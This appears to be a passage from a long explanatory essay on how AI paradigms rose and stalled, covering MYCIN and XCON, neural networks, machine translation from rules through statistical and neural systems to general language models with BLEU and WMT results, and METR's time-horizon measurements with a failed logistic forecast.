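The 0.8 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 for definitely false to 1 for definitely true. Suppose the doctor is sure of the stain and the shape but only 0.6 certain that the organism is aerobic. MYCIN takes the lowest certainty among the conditions and multiplies it by the rule's own factor, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If another rule supports the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.5, MYCIN closes half of the remaining gap to 1:

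0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74

MYCIN worked backwards from its goal of recommending a drug. The recommendation depended on the organism, so the program searched for rules that could identify it, then for the facts those rules required. It prompted the doctor to enter any facts it could not infer.

Rules also changed one another's effects. One rule recommended clindamycin and chloramphenicol most strongly against the bacterium *Bacteroides*, and another excluded clindamycin and four other drugs if the patient had meningitis. For a patient with both, chloramphenicol would rank first. A doctor could read each step and see which rule to dispute, but anyone who added a disease or drug had to work out which existing rules would then lead to bad advice.

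### MYCIN against the doctors

An early evaluation of MYCIN was hard to interpret because the judges knew which recommendations came from the program. Yu, Fagan and colleagues then ran a blinded test, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital and summarized each one. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed treatment from the summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that any came from a computer.

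| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
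| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but by only two ratings out of 80, which could easily be chance with ten cases. The study's statistical test rejected the idea that all ten prescribers were equally good, though the low scores of the student and the resident may account for that. A safer conclusion is that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists. MYCIN also prescribed drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the doctors who treated the patients covered every pathogen, but in six of the ten cases they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

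Disagreement among the judges limited everyone's score. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin. The other four judges wanted to add chloramphenicol and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

The test covered only part of a doctor's work, because people had already examined the patients and chosen what to include in each summary. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept the program, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible. Extending the program to another group of diseases would also take a lot of work. The knowledge of meningitis came from specialists, published cases and hundreds of medical records from three hospitals, and the new group would need its own rules and evaluation.

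### XCON and the labour of keeping rules correct

XCON, an expert system at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), has a longer record. DEC's customers chose from many components, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. DEC employed technical editors to catch these errors, and had tried and failed to automate their work with conventional programs. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then built XCON, a rule-based system first called R1.

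By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98%, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that XCON configured almost every DEC computer system and saved the company $25 million a year. If the 80,000 orders were spread evenly over the five years from 1981, the saving was about $1,560 an order. This is believable for such expensive machines, but any such estimate depends on what DEC would otherwise have paid people to do.

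XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980. Polit, who worked at DEC, recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that it had about 1,000 a year later and 2,500 within a few years. Later estimates go as high as 6,000. Most of the first DEC engineers who maintained it had no background in AI, and the group needed about a year, with much help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could manage alone. DEC eventually gave its trainees a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

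The rules needed constant updating because DEC kept changing its products. Wright (1993) calls this upkeep the system's most serious drawback and cites DEC's estimate that 40 to 50% of the product knowledge changed each year. If the same share of rules changed, a system with 750 rules would need 300 to 375 revisions a year, and one with 6,000 would need 2,400 to 3,000.

A simple model shows how this can stop growth. Suppose a team can write or revise W rules a year, and a share c of its N existing rules goes out of date each year. Then:

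dN/dt = W − cN

If a team can write or revise W rules a year, and each existing rule needs c revisions a year, the rule base stops growing at W/c rules, when revisions take up all the team's time. With W at 3,000 and c at 0.5, the ceiling is 6,000 rules. Starting from nothing, the team adds about 2,360 working rules in its first year but only 530 in its fourth. The gains are largest at the start, as in Ayres's version of the curve. The ceiling is not set by a law of nature, since twice as many engineers would double it.

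In the model, every revision takes the same effort, but XCON became harder to change as it grew. Its performance remained satisfactory, yet DEC began rewriting it in a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier. Returns to work on the system probably did diminish, because more of each year's labour went into keeping existing rules correct and each correction became harder.

The evidence supports little more than that. The number of rules measures effort better than performance, and accuracy could not rise far above 95 to 98%. Many later rules let XCON handle new products, which may have been worth more to DEC than greater accuracy on the old ones. If the savings were anywhere near $25 million a year, DEC also had good reason to keep paying for maintenance. Its changing catalogue made the task unusually demanding, so a system for a more stable subject might have needed much less upkeep.

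A more general difficulty was acquiring the knowledge, which AI researchers called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, writes that experts and the engineers who interviewed them could work together for years or even decades. Large systems became brittle, failing on cases slightly outside their rules, and often made mistakes that common sense would have prevented. Tacit knowledge, which Dosi and Nelson used to explain why firms stay on a trajectory, helps explain the bottleneck. An expert system needs a full statement of how skilled people do their work, which is what they find hardest to provide. Linguists who wrote rules for machine translation met the same problem.

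### The collapse of 1987 and 1988

The commercial boom ended largely because of changes in the computer market, and the cost of maintaining rules had little to do with it. Many AI groups had bought Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of symbolic AI. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) studies two of their makers, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., along with companies that sold expert-system software. Wikipedia dates the collapse of the Lisp machine market to 1987. By then ordinary workstations ran Lisp well and cost less, so customers could give up the special hardware and keep their expert systems.

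In 1988 the Strategic Computing Initiative, an American military research programme, cancelled new spending on AI. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build parallel computers for expert systems, fell short of its early promise. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes the 1980s boom as a government-funded bubble whose collapse led to a long slump known as an "AI winter".

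Funding cuts reduce the amount of research, so slower progress after 1988 is poor evidence that each unit of effort had become less productive. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* points out that commercial potential drives booms, but the busts that follow also reduce research funding. The order of events at DEC is more informative. At a conference in 1983, Polit described the difficulty of maintaining XCON, four years before the Lisp machine market collapsed and while enthusiasm for expert systems was still growing. The problem therefore existed before the funding cuts, although it did not necessarily cause them.

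### Neural networks during the symbolic years

Connectionism, the eventual successor to symbolic AI, existed throughout this period. It tries to get intelligent behaviour from neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron, an early network that learned to classify images, in 1957, the same year Newell, Shaw and Simon were reporting on Logic Theorist.

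In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on what perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, could not do. Its best-known example is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single unit turns on when the weighted sum of its inputs, w1 × x1 + w2 × x2, exceeds a threshold θ. To compute exclusive or, it must turn on for either input alone, so w1 and w2 must each exceed θ. It must also stay off when both inputs are off, so θ cannot be negative. But then w1 + w2 exceeds 2θ, which is at least θ, so the unit wrongly turns on when both inputs are on.

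The proof is correct, but adding a layer of units between input and output removes the limit. People mistook a limit on one design for a limit on the whole approach, as early forecasters did with optical lithography. Chauvet reports that during the 1970s and early 1980s symbolic researchers had almost undisputed control of AI's funding, journals and graduate programmes. Small groups, including those of David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton, kept working on networks. In 1988 Paul Smolensky described connectionism as a vigorous movement that had recently been "an obscure cult claiming a few true believers".

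Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, used citations to trace the rivalry between symbolic and connectionist AI. They searched an index of scientific papers for terms typical of each school, found 65,522 symbolic papers and 106,278 connectionist ones, and compared the number of publications cited in each collection over time. Connectionism led in the early years of the perceptron, symbolic AI in the 1970s and 1980s, and connectionism again by the 2010s. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, had its decisive success in 2012. The researchers also mapped links between the 100 authors most often cited in papers on "artificial intelligence" and found two clusters, one for each school.

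The choice of search terms affects the result. The symbolic list includes "expert system", "Prolog" and "theorem prover", but no term for formal verification, a field where symbolic methods flourished by using logic to check hardware and software. The count therefore misses symbolic work that succeeded under another name. Citations also show which school researchers were drawing on, and this may lag behind or run ahead of what that school's programs could do.

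The neural-network revival of the mid-1980s came at the height of the expert-system boom, so the crash cannot have caused it. Researchers also published important methods for learning rules and decision trees from data in 1984 and 1986. Frustration with hand-written knowledge may have encouraged that work, as Kuhn's theory would suggest, but neural networks still depended on outside developments. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, attributes their later success largely to better hardware and large datasets. These were complements, like the masks and resists that new lithography machines needed, and nobody could have predicted when they would arrive by studying expert systems alone.

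### Paradigm shifts and AI winters

Dhar uses Kuhn's theory to divide the history of AI since the late 1960s into four paradigms. In this account, each paradigm stalls at a bottleneck that the next one removes. Expert systems lasted until the late 1980s and gave way to machine learning, in which programs found rules in data but people still had to decide which features of the data mattered. Deep learning removed much of that work by learning from raw images, sound and text. The fourth paradigm, which Dhar calls "general intelligence", uses large pre-trained models that people can apply to many tasks without building a new system for each.

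The scheme explains well what each approach made easier, but it makes the sequence look tidier than it was. Kuhn's normal science has one ruling paradigm, but AI had two active schools from the start. Avigad notes that researchers discussed neural networks at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that founded the field, and that symbolic AI had one of its most famous successes in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. Dhar dates the end of the paradigm about a decade before that match. Nguyen counts three paradigms (symbolic AI, classical statistical learning and deep learning) and treats pre-trained language models as part of deep learning. Sources therefore differ on whether there have been one, two or three paradigm changes.

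The winters are also in dispute. Popular histories describe a first winter in the 1970s, after a critical report by James Lighthill led to funding cuts in Britain, and DARPA, the American defence research agency, reduced its support for university AI. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the AI community grew steadily during that decade. One count he gives rose from 1,241 people in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, or about 23% a year. Both accounts can be correct, because a field can attract new people while some funders cut their budgets. But growth in the number of people, like growth in the number of papers, does not show that research was going well.

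Haigh accepts that the slump after the 1980s boom was real, so his criticism applies only to the earlier winter. It also undermines attempts to find a regular cycle. Chauvet proposes a 30-year cycle in which early success leads to philosophical criticism, and dates that criticism to 1958, 1988 and 2018. Three dates give only two intervals, and the first date is doubtful because its main evidence, Hubert Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in 1965. Using that date shortens the first interval to 23 years.

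### Where symbolic methods survive

Neural networks took over many tasks that symbolic AI had once dominated, including image recognition, language processing and chess, but they did not always replace the older methods completely. AlphaZero, whose approach to chess surpassed Deep Blue's, uses a neural network to judge positions but still searches a tree of possible moves. Cardon and colleagues use "tree search" as one of the terms to identify symbolic papers.

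Google DeepMind's AlphaProof also combines neural and symbolic methods. It learned to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof by explicit rules, as in symbolic AI. The neural network proposes steps, and the symbolic checker rejects any that don't follow. This avoids the knowledge acquisition bottleneck because nobody has to write down how a mathematician finds a proof, only what counts as a valid one. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

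Nguyen sees a similar division of labour in language models that call external tools, which can make their results more predictable. Sun expects symbols to matter less inside AI systems and more where those systems interact with people, who need specifications they can read, properties they can verify and rules they can enforce. For example, self-driving cars that share detailed information might cross a junction without traffic lights, but pedestrians would still need a signal they could understand. It is less certain how much symbolic reasoning will remain inside the systems, because Sun assumes that learned models will keep getting richer as computing power grows.

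## Machine translation: from rules to statistics to neural networks

Machine translation has a longer record than expert systems. Researchers have worked on the same task since the 1950s and have compared their systems on shared tests since the 1990s. Four approaches have led the field: hand-written rules, statistics, neural networks built for translation, and general language models that also do many other tasks.

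### Rules and the ALPAC report

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. The obvious next step was to add words and rules. A typical rule-based system analyses the grammar of a sentence, looks up its words in a dictionary, and uses rules of the target language to order and inflect the translated words. To put "the red house" into Spanish, it finds *casa* and *rojo*, puts the adjective after the noun, and makes the article and adjective feminine to match *casa*, which gives *la casa roja*.

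In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that rule-based translation could never be both fully automatic and high quality. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," said of a child's toy box. A reader knows that "pen" here means a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought a program would need an encyclopedia of such facts and that nobody could supply one. His claim that translation requires this knowledge has held up well, but he assumed that people would have to write the facts down. Language models later learned many of them from ordinary text.

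The American government, which had spent about $20 million on machine translation research, asked a committee called ALPAC to review it. In 1966 the committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation, and that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". American funding almost disappeared for more than a decade.

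In Kuhn's terms, this was a crisis without a rival paradigm, so the rule-based one stayed in place. Peter Toma founded SYSTRAN in 1968 to sell rule-based translation. The US Air Force was using the company's Russian–English system by 1970, and the European Commission bought an English–French version in 1976. ALPAC was right about the quality of the systems it examined. But the slow progress afterwards, like the slow progress after the AI funding cuts of 1988, is poor evidence about returns to research.

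### Learning to translate from parallel text

The statistical approach came from speech recognition. Around 1990 Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and colleagues in IBM's speech group adapted a method they used for recordings, which treated the sound as a garbled version of a written sentence. They treated a French sentence f as a garbled version of an English sentence e, and looked for the English sentence with the highest probability given the French. By Bayes' rule:

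P(e | f) = P(e) × P(f | e) / P(f)

P(f) is the same for every candidate translation, so the program only has to find the e that maximises P(e) × P(f | e), which is the noisy-channel formula. P(e) is the probability that someone would write the English sentence, and researchers can estimate it from English text alone. P(f | e) measures how well the French matches the English. For *la maison bleue*, "the house blue" and "the blue house" may match the French equally well, but the second has a much higher P(e).

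Estimating P(f | e) requires parallel text, the same text in two languages. IBM used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. These match up sentence by sentence but don't show which word translates which, so the program has to infer this alignment.

Suppose the parallel text has only two sentence pairs, *la maison* / "the house" and *la fleur* / "the flower". The program starts by giving each of the three French words a probability of one third as the translation of each English word. In the first pair, *la* could then equally well match "the" or "house", so the program credits half a match to each. After both pairs, "the" has collected one full match with *la* and half a match each with *maison* and *fleur*. Dividing by the total of two makes the probability of *la* given "the" 0.5. The program then repeats the count using the new probabilities:

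| Round | *la* given "the" | *maison* given "the" | *maison* given "house" | *la* given "house" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

*La* occurs with "the" in both pairs, so the probability of that match gradually rises, and *maison* becomes the more likely match for "house". With more rounds, the correct probabilities approach 1. This example slightly simplifies the first of IBM's five models. The later ones also covered word order and how many French words each English word produces.

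The first results were modest. In their 1990 paper, Brown and colleagues tested the system on 73 French sentences and counted 48% of the translations as successes. In American government tests a few years later, the system produced more fluent English than SYSTRAN but conveyed less of the meaning.

Over the next decade researchers moved from translating single words to translating phrases, which were any short runs of words that appeared from the alignments to belong together. A phrase-based system can learn that *pomme de terre* means "potato" instead of translating it as "apple of earth". In 2005 Google's statistical system came first in the government's tests of Arabic–English and Chinese–English translation, and in 2007 Google Translate replaced SYSTRAN's rules with its own statistical system.

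Statistical translation replaced the knowledge acquisition bottleneck with a need for parallel text. Adding a language now took millions of words of already translated text instead of years of work by linguists. Little such text was machine-readable in the 1950s, so nobody could have tested the approach properly at the time of ALPAC.

### How BLEU scores a translation

Statistical researchers changed their systems constantly and could not wait for people to judge every version. In 2002 an IBM team led by Kishore Papineni published BLEU, which compares a program's output with a human reference translation. It calculates the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, and then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. If these shares are p1 to p4, then:

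BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for short output. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − r/c), where r is the reference length and c is the output length. Researchers usually multiply the BLEU score by 100.

If the reference translation is "the cat sat on the red mat" and a program produces "the cat sat on the mat", all six of the program's words match, as do four of its five pairs, three of its four triples and two of its three runs of four. The fourth root of 1 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.67 is about 0.80, and multiplying by the length penalty of 0.85 gives a BLEU score of 67 out of 100. The output "the cat was sitting on the red mat" keeps the whole meaning but scores only 41, because fewer runs of words match. BLEU's designers intended it for whole documents, where such distortions partly average out.

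BLEU's errors don't average out in comparisons between paradigms. In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn showed that BLEU ranked SYSTRAN, a rule-based system, below statistical systems even though human judges preferred SYSTRAN. Statistical systems learned to reproduce the wording of human translators, which BLEU rewards. Using BLEU probably made the change from rules to statistics look earlier and more complete than it would have seemed to people reading the translations.

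### Neural systems and the statistical plateau

By the mid-2010s some researchers thought phrase-based translation had stalled. Rico Sennrich, who built translation systems at the University of Edinburgh, gave a talk in 2016 called *Neural Machine Translation: Breaking the Performance Plateau*. On one English–German test, the score of Edinburgh's phrase-based system rose from 20.3 BLEU in 2013 to 21.5 in 2016, or 0.4 points a year. Edinburgh's neural system scored 24.7 in 2016.

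This is the pattern Foster described, but the evidence for a plateau is thin. The figures come from one university and one language pair, and are plotted by year, with no measure of effort. Edinburgh's other kind of statistical system, which used sentence grammar, rose from 19.4 to 22.1 over the same three years. In 2014 a team at the company BBN added a neural network to a strong statistical system for Arabic and gained three points. Statistical translation could still improve, although BBN's gain came from neural networks, which later replaced it.

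Researchers began work on neural translation before it was clear that statistical translation had plateaued. They published the first modern neural systems in 2013 and 2014, encouraged by the success of neural networks in recognising images and speech. In these systems, one network turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and another produces the translation from them word by word, without a table of phrases. An addition called attention lets the second network draw on different parts of the source sentence for each word it produces.

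In 2014 a neural system built by Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google scored 34.8 BLEU on English–French. It beat a standard phrase-based system, which scored 33.3, but not the best statistical system on that test, which scored 37.0. The next year a neural system from Montreal ranked first for English–German at WMT, a yearly contest in which people judge the entries. In 2016, among systems that used only the organisers' data, Edinburgh's neural systems were best or tied for best in seven of the eight translation directions they entered. Google Translate began switching to neural networks that November.

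### How much text the crossover took

The new systems did not win everywhere. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained both kinds on growing amounts of the same English–Spanish text, beginning with 1/1,024 of it and doubling the amount each time. These are three of their results:

| Parallel text (millions of English words) | Statistical (BLEU) | Neural (BLEU) |
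|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 | 28.4 | 31.1 |

They estimated the crossover at about 15 million words, between the tested amounts of 12 and 24 million.

When trained on the smallest amount of text, the neural system produced fluent Spanish unrelated to the English source. It turned a headline about a Republican strategy to counter Obama's re-election into a phrase about a coordinating body for the announcement of free determination. Its translations became respectable at 1/64 of the data, or about six million words. Researchers using the same software on the same date could therefore have found neural translation useless or the best method available, depending on how much text they had.

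Returns to data fell for both systems as the data grew. Up to 24.1 million words, each doubling of the data added an average of 1.4 points to the statistical system's score and 4.0 to the neural system's. Beyond that, a doubling added 0.9 and 1.4 points respectively. The neural system gained most on the statistical one while its scores were still lower.

The fifteen-million-word threshold depended on the statistical system used for comparison. Statistical systems could also learn from Spanish text that had no English counterpart. When Koehn and Knowles added a language model trained on two billion words of such text, the statistical system's score rose to 30.4 with the full parallel data, 0.7 points behind the neural system. The neural system needed far more than fifteen million words of parallel text to overtake this stronger statistical system.

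Subject matter had a large effect too. In their German–English experiments, the statistical system scored higher on law (34.4 to 31.1), with 18 million words of training text, but the neural system scored higher on computer software (42.1 to 39.8), with only three million. Neural systems did much worse on subjects missing from their training text. When both systems were trained on medical text, the neural system scored 3.9 on law and the statistical system 10.2. A neural system trained only on the Koran translated the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls." The statistical systems often left unfamiliar words in German, so readers could at least tell that something was wrong.

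Which system translated better also depended on sentence length. The neural system was better overall but fell behind the statistical system on sentences of 60 or more word pieces, and its translations of the longest ones were far too short. It did better than expected on rare words, correctly translating 60% of those missing from its training text, compared with 53% for the statistical system.

Engineers soon reduced several of these weaknesses. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network that relies on attention throughout, and tested it first on translation. The transformer also made possible the large language models that later displaced dedicated translation systems.

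### General language models take over

A dedicated neural system learns from parallel text and can only translate. A general large language model (LLM) learns from huge amounts of many kinds of text, most of it monolingual, and translates on request. OpenAI showed in 2020 that its GPT-3 model could do this, though in most cases not as well as the best dedicated systems. WMT's 2023 report was subtitled "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet".

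Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) reported in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, won in nine of the 11 language pairs evaluated by human judges.

In 2025 almost every team used a language model. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, compared 60 systems, and all but one of the 36 from outside teams relied on one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine, or statistically tied for best, in 14 of 16 language pairs. It equalled or beat professional human translation in ten of them. The organisers also entered NLLB, a dedicated neural model that Meta had released in 2022 for 200 languages. Judges scored translations from 0 to 100, and NLLB made the shortlist for human judging in three languages:

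| From English into | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human translator | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 92.6 | 75.6 |
| Serbian | 94.2 | 88.7 | 53.5 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 | 24.1 |

NLLB was three years old and quite small, so the table exaggerates the advantage of general models over the best dedicated system that anyone could have built by 2025. The lack of newer dedicated entries is stronger evidence of a paradigm change, because it shows where researchers expected progress. Gemini led on quality, but it cost $251 to translate the main test set, eight times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

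Specialist developers still compete, but most now start from a general model and train it further on translation. One such system, Algharb, took first place for English–Chinese with 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. SYSTRAN also entered in 2025 with a system based on a European language model, and ranked between 13th and 16th for English–Japanese. The company had begun with rules and adopted neural networks by 2016, so it survived several changes of paradigm, which Foster would not have expected of an established firm.

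The University of Amsterdam's team went further in 2026 and stopped training models for the contest. Its 2025 entry was a version of Google's Gemma model trained further on translation. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, instead prompted two general models to translate each document and then improve the translation seven times. A language model compared the eight versions in pairs and chose the winner.

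*In the Blind* (2026) reports that human annotators judged 48 systems in 2026. Automatic scores from that year's test are consistent with the 2025 results. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports average scores across 20 language pairs of 89.5 out of 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, 89.2 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 66.5 for the commercial service Microsoft Translator. Tencent's specialised language model scored 85.6 with much less computing.

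These scores should be treated with caution because language models awarded them. One of the two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also a contestant and received the highest score, 92.6. On a second measure with a different judge, GPT-6.1 Sol still scored about 15 points higher than Microsoft Translator, so the gap between general models and that service is probably real, but the order among the leaders is much less certain.

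### Tests that wore out

Automatic scores of translation quality can be misleading. In 2025, the Chinese system Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic scores in 15 of 16 language pairs, but human judges usually preferred other systems. Its developers had trained it partly on the same kind of scores, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest this is the likely reason.

The older automatic measures of translation quality now barely work for the best systems. Wu and colleagues compared several of them with human judgements of the 2025 translations, on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. The best measure scored 5 for English–Chinese and 9 for English–Russian. Language models acting as judges did better but still scored low, at 23 and 31. Human judges also disagree, especially when all the translations are good.

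Test sets also become too easy to measure progress. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, describes an expanded version of WMT's 2024 test as mostly "solved" by the best systems and much easier than the 2026 test. WMT's organisers began choosing harder texts in 2025. If they had kept the old test, scores would have levelled off near the maximum, like the top of an S-curve, even if translation was still improving. Because the test changed, the yearly scores can't be joined into one curve.

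Human translation no longer sets a fixed upper limit on translation quality either. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the 2026 entries automatically. Translations that people produced by correcting a draft had the best average rank, 1.3, while those that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The ranking may simply favour polished text, but in 2025 human judges also placed professional translations in the winning group for only six of 15 language pairs.

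At the other extreme, the best system for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, scored 9.8 out of 100 in 2025, and the human translation scored 9.6. The annotators barely agreed with one another, so the scores may reflect the judging as much as the translations. Many systems wrote in Swahili instead of Maasai.

### Dates of the changes

| Approach | First shown | First won | Lost its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
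| Rules | 1954 | No early rival; in regular use by 1970 | 2005–07 |
| Statistics | About 1990 | 2005 (Arabic and Chinese to English) | 2015–16 |
| Dedicated neural networks | 2013–14 | 2015 (English to German) | 2024 |
| General language models | 2020 | 2024 (most WMT language pairs) | Still leading in 2026 |

Statistical translation took about 15 years from its first results to a clear win, dedicated neural networks took one or two, and general language models took about four. These timescales apply to languages with plenty of text and users who care mainly about quality. Rule-based translation, the oldest approach, has survived where text is scarce. For example, the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes a system for Northern Sámi, a language of northern Scandinavia, that its developer built from dictionaries and hand-written rules.

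The last change in the table, from dedicated systems to general language models, is the most doubtful as a change of paradigm. Both are neural networks, and by 2020 both usually used the transformer. Nguyen's history of AI counts them as one paradigm and Dhar's counts them as two. The training data did change, since a general model no longer depends mainly on parallel text. Neural translation has led since about 2015 if the two count as one paradigm, but its first form lasted nine years if they count separately.

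## AI task length: what happened when S-curves were fitted to an unfinished trend

The language models that took over translation also write software. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a programming task they can complete, and has found that this length has grown exponentially. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's figures and argued that growth might soon level off. Most forecasts of a ceiling take decades to check, but this one took only months because METR kept testing new models.

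### Measuring models by task length

Many AI tests report a percentage of correct answers and, like the older translation tests, become too easy to measure progress. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure without an upper bound, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take humans.

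METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and computer security to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Models then attempt the same tasks. The chance that a model with horizon h completes a task of length t is modelled as:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

The number β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 0.6, the model should complete 70% of half-hour tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks. Actual results are less smooth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

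This formula is a logistic curve, but it describes how one model's results vary with task length and implies nothing about progress over time. To measure progress, METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, which makes the fitted trend in the horizon exponential. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and release date accounted for 98% of the variation in their logarithms.

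### A logistic fit to 15 models

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It used the horizons themselves instead of their logarithms. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. METR had also tried a logistic curve, but that curve's inflection point was far in the future.

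They also proposed a model with two parts:

horizon = γ1 × b × (1 + γ2 × r)

Here b is the quality of the base model, which depends on its size and training data, and r is the quality of its reasoning, which comes from further training to work through problems step by step. OpenAI introduced this training with o1-preview in September 2024, and r is zero for models without it. Ge and colleagues modelled b and r with separate logistic curves. The inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. In this account, reasoning took over as the source of growth when base models began to stall, and would itself stall without a new breakthrough.

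Ge and colleagues offered this as a plausible alternative to METR's exponential and said that continued exponential growth was plausible too.

### How the forecast fared

The single logistic curve had a low ceiling, at most a little over five hours. Its typical error across the 15 horizons was 5 minutes, so it cannot have missed any one of them by more than about 20 minutes. This means the curve was at most 157 minutes when GPT-5 came out. That was two months after the inflection point, when a logistic curve is already above half its ceiling, so the ceiling was at most twice 157 minutes.

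| Model | METR result published | 50% time horizon | Seven-month doubling, extended from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 4.1 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week | 10 hours |

The paper's 15 models did not include Claude Opus 4.5, although METR had published its result seven weeks before the paper appeared. Opus 4.6 followed within weeks of the paper's publication. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. A work week is roughly eight times the highest ceiling the logistic fit allowed.

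The two-part model did better, but its forecast was also too low. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. That exponential was already too slow by February. Each part of the model can at most double after its inflection point, so the forecast could rise at most fourfold after June 2026. If it had reached about six hours by then, as the seven-month trend implies, it could not exceed about 25 hours.

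The later horizon estimates are uncertain, but not uncertain enough for the forecast to hold. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, reported in the blog Planned Obsolescence that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. In May, it began warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it has since added longer tasks.

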